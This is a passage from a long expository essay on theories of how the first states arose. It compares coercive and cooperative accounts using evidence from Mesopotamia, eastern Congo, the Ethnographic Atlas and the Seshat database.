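The factors 1 − *t* and ⅓ + *t* always add up to four thirds, so their product is again largest when they are equal, at a tax rate of one third. The table shows what the group receives at different rates.

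| Tax rate | Output | Tax revenue | Group's quarter of after-tax income | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 33.3% | 66.7 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 6.3 | 31.3 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 2.3 | 23.3 |

The group could raise more tax at 50%, but it would lose more in its own earnings than it gained in revenue. The larger its share of ordinary income, the lower the tax it prefers. In this example, a group that earned half of that income would choose no tax.

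The same self-interest gives the ruler a reason to protect his subjects. If keeping robbers away raises their potential output from 100 to 110, his revenue at a 50% tax rate rises from 25 to 27.5, so he will pay up to 2.5 for guards even if he doesn't care about his subjects' welfare. This incentive depends on how long he expects to rule. At 25 a year, he needs four years to collect what he could seize in a single raid on a full harvest, so he gains more by plundering if he expects a rival to drive him out sooner.

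In Olson's model the ruler needs his subjects' work but not their approval. Their only protection is that they produce less when he takes more. If output stayed at 100 whatever the tax, he would take all of it. The model describes how someone with a monopoly of force would behave, but not how he got it or whether the first rulers were like him.

### Crops that a ruler can seize

A tax collector also has to be able to find what people produce and carry it off. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that this is why virtually all classical states relied on grain. He found "no cassava states" in the historical record, and none based on yams, taro or sweet potatoes.

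*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) turns this observation into a theory and tests it. Farmers have to harvest cereals within a short season and store them to eat through the year, so a collector knows when to come and where to look. Grain also keeps well and provides a lot of energy for its weight, so a distant elite can live on what it confiscates. Such an elite could hardly live on confiscated cassava, because farmers can leave it in the ground and dig it up at any time of year, and it soon rots once out of the ground. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, which makes them heavy to move.

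Like Carneiro, Mayshar and colleagues reject the idea that a food surplus had to come first. In their account, taxation can create the surplus. If farmers grow just enough grain to live on and an elite takes part of it, some farmers starve or have fewer children, and the population shrinks. The remaining farmers each have more land and produce more, until they can feed themselves and pay the tax.

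Their formal model adds bandits. Farmers divide their land between tubers, which nobody can take, and cereals, which bandits and tax collectors can. A state survives only if its taxes cover the fixed cost of keeping bandits away, and this happens only where cereals yield so much more than tubers that farmers grow them despite the losses. As in Olson's example, farmers in the model are better off under an elite interested only in revenue than among bandits, partly because the elite can commit to a moderate tax.

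For their main test, Mayshar and colleagues used data on 1,248 societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of pre-industrial societies. The *Atlas* ranks political organisation in five levels, from no authority above the local community to large states. Societies that lived mainly on cereals ranked on average 0.7 of a level higher than the rest. But hierarchy may have come first, since a chief who wants taxes may make his subjects grow grain. The economists therefore used climate data to calculate how many more calories cereals could yield in each place than roots or tubers. Rulers cannot change the climate, so if societies are more hierarchical where cereals have a larger advantage, hierarchy is unlikely to have caused the choice of crop.

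By this method, growing cereals raised a society's hierarchy by slightly more than one level, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. Land productivity had no significant effect after adjustment for the choice of crop. Societies that farmed without cereals were no more hierarchical than those that did not farm. In a much smaller sample of 56 societies, cereal growers also bore heavier taxes, although one version of this result was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between continents.

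The *Atlas* is a poor window on the earliest states. About 69% of its societies date from the first half of the twentieth century and another 25% from the nineteenth. Mayshar and colleagues tried to make up for this with other data:

- For the territories of 159 modern countries, they found that states in AD 450 tended to be where wild relatives of cereals grew and wild relatives of roots and tubers did not.
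- After 1492, ships carried maize, potatoes, cassava and other crops between the continents. Hierarchy afterwards increased where the exchange had raised the advantage of cereals over roots, but a rise in land productivity alone had no such effect.
- In an atlas of dated archaeological sites, 825 of them from before the local start of farming and 3,309 from after it, farming led to more traces of complex societies only where it had probably begun with cereals.

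It is hard to see how one hidden factor could produce all these results, and they are strong evidence against the theory that fertile land alone produced states. They do less to settle whether states arose from coercion or cooperation, because nearly all the study's figures are also compatible with a cooperative theory. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics do not identify how cereals led to hierarchy. Grain can be seized, but a village can also store it together, and a common granary needs a manager. Grain is also easy to trade, and traders benefit from common laws.

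The study also cannot explain the timing of the first states. Farmers in China and India probably domesticated rice 8,000 to 9,000 years ago, but Erlitou, the earliest Chinese state on the usual list, dates from about 1900 BC. People therefore grew grain for several thousand years before anyone built a state on it. The Kuikuru case does not help to decide between this theory and Carneiro's, because the Kuikuru had both room to flee and a crop that was not worth seizing.

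### Bandits who settled in eastern Congo

There are no eyewitness accounts of the first rulers beginning to collect taxes, but people in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have seen armed groups do so. The central government lost control of much of the region in the 1990s. One group, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017 and controlled 108 villages. It counted the population, levied a monthly tax on 38,480 adults, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own anthem. It came close to meeting Carneiro's definition of a state.

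Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, asked when such groups settle down. His surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, with 411 mining sites between them, and used the memories of local experts and households to reconstruct each village's history year by year from 1995 to 2013. He then compared how armed groups behaved when the world price of coltan rose and when that of gold rose. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in bags of up to 75 kilograms. A day's gold weighs between 0.1 and 10 grams, and miners hide it, sometimes by swallowing it. Armed men can therefore easily tax coltan on its way out, but they rarely find the gold.

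In 2000, after Sony announced the PlayStation 2, firms that process coltan rushed to buy it speculatively, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset. Congolese armed groups had little influence on either price, so the changes worked somewhat like an experiment that varied how much the groups could take.

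When the coltan boom began in 2000, the share of coltan-producing municipalities that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold-producing ones. But the attackers often stayed. They set up monopolies of force at the mines, taxed the coltan as it left and protected the miners, especially near airstrips from which traders could export the ore. When the price of gold rose, armed groups settled in the villages where families spent the miners' earnings. They sold work permits to miners, taxed people and market stalls, and set up offices to collect the taxes and courts to settle disputes.

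Sánchez de la Sierra measured the overall response with an index that combined control by an armed group, protection and, at the mines, taxes. A doubling of the coltan price raised the index at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how much places normally differ). A doubling of the gold price raised the corresponding index in the villages by 0.33 standard deviations. These average effects are modest, but they follow the pattern a theory of extraction predicts, since the groups settled wherever they could tax the new wealth.

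The coltan boom had the opposite effect on government in the villages. The groups dismantled tax offices and courts they already had there, since a roadblock now brought in more money for less effort. They had administered the villagers when they needed money from them, and did so less once ore provided it.

The effect on ordinary people depended on who the rulers were. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by livestock purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Compared with having no armed ruler, rule by a militia raised his index by 0.24 standard deviations, and rule by Congolese army soldiers, who ran their own illegal rackets, raised it by 0.32. Armed groups that represented foreign ethnic interests brought no gain. Rulers may choose places that are about to prosper anyway, so he also studied a 2003 peace agreement that made some groups leave, and concluded that the difference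 between militias and foreign-linked groups was real.

He explains the difference by how much each group cared about the population. But the militias' positive effect came from regional militias, which often had weak ties to the villages they ruled. The effect of village militias was statistically insignificant, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone. Yet households regarded regional militias as legitimate in only 20% of cases, compared with 75% for village militias. People can apparently gain from a ruler whose authority they reject, as Olson's model implies.

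Later research in the same region supports Olson's claim that bandits plunder less when they expect to keep collecting taxes. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues found that when a military operation stopped rebels from taxing villages, the rebels plundered the same people instead. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues concluded that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only while they can count on regular takings far into the future.

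The Congolese studies are the best evidence that extraction can lead armed men to tax villagers, protect them and settle their disputes within a few years. They cannot show that the earliest rulers began this way. The Congolese groups had automatic rifles and foreign buyers, and they already knew what a state was. The NDC-R, for example, collected its poll tax with tokens like those the Belgian colonial government had used. The villages also had chiefs before the armed groups arrived. The first rulers had no earlier state to copy, and they mostly taxed farmers, whose harvests do not increase sixfold in value in a few years. Moreover, the new states that Allen and colleagues studied in southern Iraq formed where there was less to seize.

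## Did the first states arise from cooperation?

If early rulers did not have to force people into a state, they must have offered something that people wanted. In social contract theory, this was mainly peace. The anthropologist Elman Service and the historian Karl Wittfogel proposed more specific benefits, which archaeologists and ethnographers could look for.

### Sharing goods and settling quarrels

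Service set out his account most fully in *Origins of the State and Civilization* (1975). Suppose a village on the coast fishes, one inland grows yams, and a third in the hills has good stone for axes. Each does best by concentrating on what its land provides, as long as it can count on the others for the rest. A man whom all three trust collects what each has to spare and hands it out again at feasts. People keep bringing him goods because they take home things they could not have produced. The job takes experience, which he can pass on to a son, and the villages come to rely on somebody doing it. A trusted man's personal standing could therefore turn into a hereditary office, a step that Carneiro's account of the war leader does not explain.

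Such a chief could also judge quarrels. Among people without a chief, a mediator can only persuade, and two feuding families may not accept that anyone has authority over them both. A chief on whom both depend has a better chance of getting them to keep a settlement. Service thought that the first states grew out of chiefdoms like these, and that benefits and religious awe held them together more than force did. He saw no evidence that a propertied class had founded any of them to suppress the poor.

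Polynesia was one of his main examples, but the archaeologist Timothy Earle found that Hawaii did not fit his theory. On the island of Kauai, a typical community held a strip of land running from the mountains to the sea, so its members could fish, grow taro and cut timber themselves. They had little need for a chief to exchange these things for them. Redistribution in Hawaii was closer to a tax, since the chiefs collected large amounts of food and goods, gave most of it to their retainers and to other chiefs, and returned little to the commoners.

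Earle's objection concerns chiefs from around the time of European contact, whose ancestors may have shared more generously. It still removes one of Service's best cases. Service's point about quarrels is better supported, since the Alur king did little besides mediate and make rain.

Service also arranged societies in stages, from band to tribe to chiefdom to state. Heldring followed political communities over time in the Seshat database and found little evidence that they progressed through such stages. At every level, communities were at least as likely to return to a simpler form or disappear as to stay where they were or move up. Communities therefore often lost their chiefs and kings, despite any benefits those rulers offered.

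### Irrigation with and without a state

In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), Wittfogel argued that large-scale irrigation needed central management. Thousands of people have to dig at the same time, and someone has to plan the work, make them turn up and share out the water. The managers gained an organisation that reached every village, which they could also use to collect taxes and raise armies. Irrigation met a common need, but in his view it made its managers despots because no other group had a comparable organisation.

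Allen and colleagues cite research by Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender that links historical dependence on irrigation to autocracy today. This is better evidence for Wittfogel's claim that irrigation strengthened rulers than for his claim that it created them, since irrigation could strengthen rulers who were already in place.

Carneiro objected that states in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico had formed well before anyone there irrigated on a large scale. People have also managed canals without a state. The Hohokam, who lived around what is now Phoenix, Arizona, dug hundreds of kilometres of canals, and archaeologists have found no evidence of a state there. The Ifugao of the northern Philippines irrigated terraced mountainsides without one.

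Bali had kings, but its rice farmers shared out water through their own associations, called subaks, and a network of water temples. Farmers upstream could have taken all the water they wanted, but the anthropologist Stephen Lansing explained that sharing it helped them control pests. When neighbours harvest at the same time, the bare fields starve the rats and insects. If upstream farmers take too much water, those downstream have to plant at a different time, and the pests can move back and forth between the fields.

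Canals require agreement among their users, but not always a ruler. Where states did form around canals, we still need to explain why an association of farmers was not enough.

### The river shift of about 2850 BCE

Until about 3500 BCE much of southern Iraq was marsh, and people lived on fish, shellfish, waterfowl and grazing animals. Then the climate became drier, the sea level in the Persian Gulf fell, and the marshes disappeared. By about 3000 BCE people could farm close to a river, but to farm further away they had to work together to bring water there.

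The river ran above the level of the plain, between natural banks that its own sediment had built up. After extreme rain in the mountains of Turkey and Syria, it could break through a bank and take another course to the sea. Farmers downstream of the break could lose their water within weeks, and the nearest river might be 30 to 40 kilometres away, while nothing changed upstream. Allen and colleagues date the first such shift to about 2850 BCE.

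If farmers wanted an authority to coordinate canals, new states should therefore have formed where the river had moved away. If instead an elite wanted harvests to tax, new states should have formed where the river still flowed or had newly arrived.

To find out where states formed, Allen and colleagues divided the plain, which is about the size of Belgium, into 1,374 squares of 5 by 5 kilometres. They recorded what archaeologists had found in or near each square for five periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. A square counted as having lost the river if its centre was within five kilometres of it in one period but not in the next. They left out squares that the river had moved towards or that the surveyors had skipped, which left 932.

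The economists compared the change in the squares that lost the river with the change in the others. This allowed for any lasting differences between the two groups and for the spread of states across the whole plain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of squares inside a state rose from 5% to 40% where the river left and from 5% to 26% elsewhere. The increases are 35 and 21 percentage points, so the river's shift would account for the difference of 14 points.

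This reasoning assumes that both groups would have changed in similar ways if the river had not shifted. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups had changed in similar ways before the shift. The locations of earlier settlements, cities and canals were also unrelated to where the river later moved, which suggests that people had not diverted it.

The real estimate was 14 points as well. The table gives the main effects of losing the river.

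| Outcome | Effect of losing the river | Average over all squares and periods |
|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | +14 points | 6% |
| Canal within five kilometres | +12 points | 28% |
| Nearest city has a defensive wall | +11 points | 14% |
| Nearest city has left tablets (the measure of tribute) | +21 points | 19% |
| Palaces, temples and ziggurats (large raised platforms) in the nearest city | +0.44 | 0.70 |

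The average of 6% in the first row is low because few squares belonged to any state in the first four periods. The figure for the last period, 24%, gives a fairer idea of the effect's size. Nearly all of the effect came from new states, centred on Abu Salabikh, Nippur, Adab, Umma and Larsa. Uruk and Eshnunna, which already had governments, also gained territory, but existing states did not expand measurably more where the river had left than elsewhere.

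The borders are the least reliable part of the data. For the period before 2900 BCE, Allen and colleagues counted only squares within six kilometres of a governing city, and for later periods they used reconstructed borders. Irrigation helped to define these borders, because a city's territory tended to reach as far as its canals, so the link between states and the need for canals may partly result from how the borders were drawn. But when they ignored borders and checked only whether the nearest city had an administrative building, the effect was 16 points.

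The small number of cases is harder to address. Every square near Nippur shares Nippur's palace and wall, so the 932 squares provide far fewer independent observations. The effects remained statistically significant after an adjustment for similarities between neighbouring squares, but the evidence still comes from one river shift and a few cities.

### A government made of lineages

Before the shift, most people in southern Iraq lived in lineages, whose leaders settled quarrels among their members. A city was usually a cluster of self-governing neighbourhoods, each of them a lineage. According to Allen and colleagues, the new governments repeated this pattern one level up. One lineage led the others, and its head, the *lugal*, made decisions with the heads of the other lineages and probably an assembly. He had no direct power over the members of those lineages, whose own leaders passed on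 the tribute and provided the labour for the canals. The government coordinated who did what.

Government scribes wrote most, if not all, of the surviving tablets from this period, mainly to record economic transactions. The economists searched 5,885 of them for Sumerian keywords. *Lugal* appears only after the shift. The share of tablets that mention a *gal*, a chief of probably lower rank, rose by about 40%, which fits a government that worked through lineage heads. References to canals also became more common, and tribute appears for the first time, though on only a small share of tablets.

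Translators usually render *lugal* as "king", which Allen and colleagues consider an anachronism. It literally means "big man" and could refer to the head of a household. The Assyriologist Thorkild Jacobsen thought that assemblies first chose a *lugal* to lead them in war, much like Carneiro's temporary commander. The word's appearance is good evidence of a new position, but we can't tell from it whether the first holders gained that position through a role in building or running canals or through leadership in war.

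Much of the evidence that rulers left canal work to local groups comes from later centuries, particularly the city of Lagash around 2400 BCE and the kingdom of Ur just before 2000 BCE. If these more powerful rulers still depended on local groups, the first rulers probably did too. A *lugal* of this kind needed the lineage heads more than guards, because without them he could not collect tribute or get canals dug.

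### Uruk, walls and tribute

Uruk had several public buildings around 3900 BCE, a thousand years before the river moved, and four other cities had administrative buildings by the time it did, so the shift cannot explain the first governments in Iraq. Allen and colleagues accept that some cities already governed themselves and the land around them. They argue that the shift led to the new states that formed afterwards, some of which governed larger territories. But the people of Umma and Nippur lived within a few days' walk of Uruk and could have borrowed the idea of a government from it. The study is strong evidence about why people form a state when they already know of one, but weaker evidence about why the first states formed.

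The walls are also ambiguous evidence. The economists count them as a public good, but people seldom build a wall unless they expect an attack. Only Abu Salabikh had a wall in the last period before the shift, and nine cities had one in the next period. The nine included Uruk and Eshnunna, which already had governments, so the whole region may have become more dangerous. Abu Salabikh also fits the economists' argument poorly because, in the data, it had its wall before it had any administrative building. Its people seem to have produced a large public good without a state.

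Benati and Guerriero (2020) report in *The origins of the state* that written sources contain no evidence of organised war against outsiders between 3100 and 2600 BCE. But the tablets are mostly accounting records, so the lack of references to war is weak evidence that there was none. Benati and Guerriero themselves date the spread of copper weapons, fortifications and conscripted armies to between 3100 and 2550 BCE.

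The economists measured the 21-point effect on tribute indirectly. They counted a city as receiving tribute if archaeologists had found tablets there, because most tablets record the collection or redistribution of tribute. Such records could equally list forced payments, so the economists' case that people paid willingly rests on where the states formed and on the canals and walls that people got in return.

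A defender of the coercive theory could reply that canals made extraction easier. Farmers at the far end of a canal, unlike those beside a river, depend on whoever controls the water upstream, and they would lose their irrigated land if they left. A ruler might therefore prefer farmers who had lost the river and relied on a canal instead. Olson's stationary bandit would pay to dig the canal if later taxes covered the cost.

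This reply is less convincing about how the states began. Several communities had to agree to dig before there was anything to tax, and a strong man looking for revenue could have taken it more easily where the river still ran. Cooperation therefore better explains why these states began where they did. But in the data, the period after the shift lasts until about 2700 BCE, some 150 years later. If farmers founded a government in 2840 BCE and its leaders began to exploit them in 2780, the grid data would look the same as if the arrangement had stayed voluntary.

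### Why so few communities formed states

People everywhere have had disputes to settle and shared works to build, yet very few founded a state. Allen and colleagues attribute this to the alternatives people had. When a river shifted away from a farmer's land, he could move to its new course or take up herding, so a state had to offer him more than either of those options.

They tested this by splitting the squares into groups. Where many people had lived before the shift, losing the river raised state membership by 18 points, compared with 3 where few had. The effect was 16 points where irrigation could improve harvests the most, and slightly negative elsewhere. The layout of the villages also mattered. The plain slopes towards the south-east, so one canal could water several villages in a north-south line, but villages in an east-west line each needed their own. The effect was 22 points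 for north-south layouts and about zero for east-west ones.

Dense populations and rich harvests also attract tax collectors, so the first two results fit either theory. The layout of the villages is better evidence for cooperation, because it determined whether neighbours had to share a canal.

None of these results explains why the Iraqi villages formed states instead of associations like the Balinese subaks. The difference may have been small, since a *lugal* who could not command individuals and had to work through the heads of other lineages was not very different from the chairman of a subak. Some of these new states may not yet have met Carneiro's definition of a state.

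The first states became more recognisable as states when cities took over from lineages in enforcing agreements. Historians cited by Allen and colleagues say that, from about 2000 BCE, assemblies stopped making decisions by consensus and slavery became more important.

Even so, rulers kept building canals. The rivers shifted five more times, the last around 450 CE. After the first two of the six shifts, squares that lost the river became 15 percentage points more likely to have a canal. After the other four, when states governed most or all of the plain, they became 10 points more likely to have one. Allen and colleagues take this as a sign of some reciprocity between rulers and ruled. But a ruler who cared only about revenue would also have built canals, because dry fields produced no tax revenue.

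### When rulers had to share power

Benati and Guerriero also favour cooperation, but their account starts from inequality. An elite controls the land but needs the work of people with skills it lacks. Promising them a share of the harvest is not enough, because the elite could break the promise once the harvest was in. Instead, it can give them secure rights to land, or a say in how much to tax and how to spend the revenue.

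How much the elite has to concede depends on the expected harvest. Suppose a farmer will work only if he gets the equivalent of at least 10 units of grain in return, and he values each unit spent on public works as much as a unit of grain. If the expected harvest is 40 units, the elite can win him over by spending a quarter of it on works he wants, and it keeps control of taxes and spending. If a drought reduces the expected harvest to 12, nearly all of it has to go on such works. In the model, the elite then lets the farmer decide on taxes and spending himself, because he would not cooperate otherwise. The elite therefore shares more power when conditions are bad.

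Benati and Guerriero find this pattern in Mesopotamian history. Droughts between 3800 and 3300 BCE made irrigation more valuable, and landholders gave up power to priests who could organise it. This could explain why government arose early in places such as Uruk, which the river shift cannot explain. From about 2850 BCE, further droughts made the temples share power with military leaders, who offered people land in return for labour and army service. When the climate improved after 2550 BCE, the palaces became more powerful than the temples.

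*The Origins of Political Institutions and Property Rights* (Benati, Guerriero and Zaina, 2022) tested the theory on 44 Mesopotamian political units, observed every fifty years from 3050 to 1750 BCE. Lower temperatures in the growing season were associated with a wider division of power and stronger land rights for farmers. Where more groups shared power, public and religious buildings were more numerous and conscripted armies more common. The results changed little when the analysis accounted for wars, revolts and shifts in the rivers' courses. But the data begin after the first states had formed, so they show how rulers shared power rather than how anyone first came to rule.

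Benati and Guerriero go further and argue that violence had little influence on institutions. They point out that rulers crushed virtually all of the 63 rebellions of the Old Babylonian period, in the early second millennium BCE. But this is weak evidence that force was unimportant. Rulers who could defeat nearly every rebellion did not have to give in to rebels, and some may still have made concessions in advance to prevent another revolt.

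They also report that in Ebla, in Syria, and Lagash, craftsmen could make metal weapons only inside the palace, which issued the weapons to conscripted soldiers only for battles. Such a ruler needed his subjects to farm and fight, which gave them some bargaining power in a bad year, but he kept the weapons himself between wars.

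## Which theory fits when many societies are compared?

We cannot infer what usually happened elsewhere from a handful of cases in southern Iraq or eastern Congo, but we might from a comparison of hundreds of societies. The most ambitious comparisons use Seshat, the database in which Susiana and Egypt are classified as unitary states.

### How a historical judgement becomes a number

Seshat divides the past into polities, meaning politically independent units of any size from a village to an empire. The version that Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* covers 373 polities that occupied 35 areas in ten world regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. In each region, the researchers picked at least one area where complex societies developed early, one where they developed late and one in between. The data describe each area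 century by century.

Many of the entries are yes-or-no answers based on strict rules. For example, a polity has "full-time bureaucrats" only if some of its officials did nothing but administration. If chiefs did this work, or if the officials were also priests or army commanders, the coder enters "absent". A government building counts only if it was separate from the ruler's palace. Turchin and colleagues add up eleven such answers, which also cover professional soldiers, judges and written law, and divide the total by eleven to score how specialised the government was, from 0 to 1. A polity with professional officers, soldiers and priests but none of the other eight features scores 3/11, or 0.27.

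These rules make distant societies comparable, but the score does not measure how concentrated power was. A parliamentary government and an absolute monarchy with the same courts and civil service would get the same score. The old kingdom of Rwanda, which Heldring describes as running on an army and personal patronage without writing or a formal bureaucracy, would score low even though its king had much direct power. The sample also leans towards settled and relatively complex societies, as *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) points out, so it contains few of the small groups that had no rulers.

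### Seventeen candidate causes

Turchin and colleagues studied what made polities larger and more complex. They used three outcomes: size, which combines population, territory and the largest settlement; the number of levels in the army, administration and settlement pattern; and the score for specialised government. They took 17 possible causes from existing theories.

Two things that rise together may not influence each other, or the influence may run opposite to what a theory proposes. The researchers therefore tested whether a possible cause in one century helps predict the outcome in the next, after accounting for the outcome's earlier level. For example, if large polities tend to acquire better weapons, but better weapons are not followed by growth, then weapons are a result of size rather than a cause of it.

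Each of the 17 candidate causes can be in the model or out of it, which allows 131,072 combinations. The researchers ranked these combinations by a score that rewards accurate predictions and penalises every additional cause. The table shows how the candidates fared.

| Type of explanation | What represented it in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Crop yields; time since farming became common | Yields significant for all three outcomes, time for two |
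| Public works and the economy | Roads, water supply and food stores; irrigation; size of the largest settlement; markets; money; writing | No significant effect |
| Growing size | Population; territory | No significant effect |
| Conflict within society | Social classes; levels of command; cereal crops | No significant effect |
| Religion | Belief in gods who punish wrongdoing; human sacrifice | No significant effect |
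| War between societies | Range of weapons and armour; iron and cavalry | Iron and cavalry strongest for all three outcomes, weapons and armour significant for two |

Models that combined farming with public works and the economy did much worse than models that combined farming with war. The gaps in the ranking score were between 23 and 63 points, and Turchin and colleagues consider the weaker model to have essentially no support when the gap is 10 points.

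The effect of iron and cavalry on size is easiest to see in their equation. They measure size on a scale where 3 stands for a polity of about 1,000 people and 6 for one of about a million. Apart from random disturbances, the prediction for the next century is:

next size = −0.24 + 1.2 × size − 0.04 × size² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

For a region that has farmed for 4,000 years and harvests one tonne per hectare, but has neither iron nor cavalry, the equation settles at a size of 4.68, or about 48,000 people. When both arrive, the last variable rises from 0 to 2 and adds 0.32 each century. The polity grows to about 100,000 people after one century and 420,000 after four, and the squared term eventually stops its growth at about 1.2 million. This delay resembles the historical one, since empires of more than three million square kilometres appeared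 three or four centuries after cavalry reached the main regions of Eurasia.

Cavalry is a particularly useful variable because stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented it, and it spread from there. This makes it unlikely that the link arises only because large states develop better ways of fighting.

The equations account for around 90% of the variation in all three outcomes, but much of this accuracy comes from including each polity's state a century earlier, which it usually still resembles. Without that information, they account for 58% to 71%.

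The result also explains little about the first states. Iron and cavalry began to spread together around 1000 BCE, about three thousand years after Uruk's first public buildings and two thousand after the unification of Egypt. The Zapotecs formed their state without either. Turchin and colleagues deliberately draw no line between states and other polities, and their strongest finding is about how existing polities became empires.

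This may also explain an apparent conflict with Mayshar and colleagues, who found more hierarchy among peoples who grew cereals. Cereals made no significant difference in the analysis by Turchin and colleagues. Mayshar and colleagues compared over a thousand mostly recent societies to find out why some had rulers above the village, whereas Turchin and colleagues asked what made a polity grow from one century to the next. Cereals could make it easier for rulers to begin collecting taxes without helping later rulers to expand their territory.

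### Why war does not settle the argument

Turchin and colleagues present their result as evidence against theories in which states grew because they provided useful services. But war between groups can affect the people inside them in two quite different ways, so the result does not by itself show that the coercive theory is right.

Suppose that horsemen begin to raid ten farming villages. The villages may agree to pay for joint patrols and obey one commander, or the strongest village may acquire iron weapons first and subdue the other nine. In either case, the database would show a single larger polity with more weapons a century later. The three outcomes don't record whether the villagers joined or were conquered.

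Turchin and colleagues mention Kamehameha I of Hawaii, who conquered the whole archipelago with Western arms soon after they became available. But they explain the general effect of war mainly by selection between groups, in which badly organised and uncooperative polities lose to those whose members work together. They even treat a large range of weapons and armour as a sign of "cooperative investment" in defence. It could also reflect coercion, since a ruler can buy armour with tribute taken by force and then use it against the people who paid.

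The evidence against public works is also weaker than the scores suggest. The variable counts works that a polity already had, but in the cooperative theory the cause is the need for them. In the Iraqi river study, canals and new states appeared in the same period, after farmers had lost their water. A method that tests whether canals in one century predict a bigger state in the next could easily miss this connection. The comparative study does count against the idea that states generally built roads and markets first and grew as a result. It counts equally against the Marxist form of the coercive theory, because social classes did not predict growth either.

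### Can the data bear the weight?

Several of the same researchers had used Seshat in a 2019 article in *Nature*, which reported that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. They retracted it in 2021. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) recount in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* that critics had shown that most of the relevant values were missing and that the analysis had treated the missing values as evidence that such beliefs were absent. When the critics used only the observed values, the result reversed. The Seshat team later published a corrected analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and maintained that the main findings had not changed significantly.

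The 2022 study of war and farming avoided this mistake by filling gaps with a range of plausible values instead of zeros. But the retraction also drew attention to the entries themselves. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues (2020), historians, archaeologists and analysts who work on a rival database, had examined them in *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*. They rechecked the religious entries for 12 Chinese polities and found that fewer than a third agreed with those of specialists. For 63% of all polities, the published files listed no expert who had checked the entries on religion and ritual. Research assistants had also copied answers from one period to the next. For the middle Yellow River valley, 110 entries rested on 16 separate observations. A single observation about ritual under the Shang dynasty was reused for every polity up to the Ming, more than two thousand years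 later.

One disputed entry shows how much can depend on the choice of expert. Seshat recorded the late Shang as lacking a moralising god on the authority of one scholar, but two other eminent specialists disagreed with him. Slingerland and colleagues argued that the entry should be "present", or at least 0.66. Turchin replied in *they call it coding errors* that the Early Shang already ruled a million people or more between 1650 and 1250 BCE, centuries before moralising gods appear in the Seshat data. He has a point about the order of events, since the late Shang came after this large society whichever expert was right. The Seshat team also told its critics that the published files did not fully show the experts' involvement, and added more names.

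These criticisms are mostly about religion. There is some reason to trust the military data more, because it is easier to establish whether an army had iron swords than what a society believed its gods cared about. But according to the team's own description of its methods, research assistants could collect facts about social complexity with less supervision, with experts reviewing them later. Answers copied from one century to the next would be a particular problem for a method that relies on timing. If an assistant carried "no bureaucrats" forward for three centuries because no new source turned up, the government would seem to change later than it did, and each century would seem to predict the next better than it does.

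### Most early states did not last

In a working paper from October 2025 that has not been peer reviewed, Heldring used the same database to study what happened to individual polities. He started with 143 early polities, chosen to represent many language families and excluding large empires, and traced their 156 successors. Seshat records a successor when a polity continues in the same area but something important about it changes, for instance because a new elite arrives.

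Heldring sorted the polities into three levels by how far the centre controlled the regions. Polities at the low level had no recognisable centre or consisted of many independent groups. At the middle level, local rulers acknowledged a centre but ran most of their own affairs. The high level included unitary states and confederations with a working central government.

| Level at the start | Successor low, or none | Successor middle | Successor high |
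|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.5% | 9.9% | 25.5% |
| Middle | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| High | 38.3% | 11.7% | 50.0% |

Half of the transitions from the middle level and half of those from the high level led to a lower level or to disappearance. The exact odds are uncertain. Heldring writes that middle-level polities were about six times more likely to vanish than to advance, but this is impossible given his own table, in which 30% advanced and at most 50% vanished.

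When a small kingdom "vanished" from the record, an empire may also have absorbed it, leaving its people under a more powerful ruler than before. This would reconcile Heldring's result with that of Turchin and colleagues. Rulers could have a precarious hold on their own states while the world's biggest states grew, just as most businesses fail even in decades when the largest companies grow.

Heldring also tested whether people who knew about centralised rule avoided it. He compared polities with and without a centralised neighbour, and says in his introduction that those near a state were less likely to be states themselves. This would fit Clastres's view that many peoples understood what rulers were and refused to have them. But the detailed results are less clear. Heldring sets aside the most centralised category because his method of comparison inflates it among polities without a centralised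 neighbour, and he describes the remaining distributions as "very similar".

He also defines a neighbour broadly, as any centralised polity within 1,500 kilometres, about the distance from London to Rome, in the same 500-year period. Many people could have had such a neighbour without hearing of it. The comparison also can't distinguish a community that rejected a state from one that was too poor to support it. Still, the finding makes it doubtful that states spread simply because people learned about them.

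Heldring also found no relationship between size and centralisation among polities smaller than 400,000 square kilometres. He compared the eight usual first states with 51 other early polities that scholars could have chosen, including Aksum in Ethiopia and Cahokia in North America, and found a similar variety of organisation in both groups. Theories based on those eight cases may therefore be explaining which societies archaeologists noticed.

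### Whose money the ruler needed

In *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States* (2008), the anthropologists Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher compared thirty well-documented premodern states, from classical Athens to Ming China, to find out why some governments served their subjects better than others. They distinguished between revenue raised from a broad population of taxpayers and revenue that a ruler could obtain without them, for example from royal estates, control of long-distance trade or conquest.

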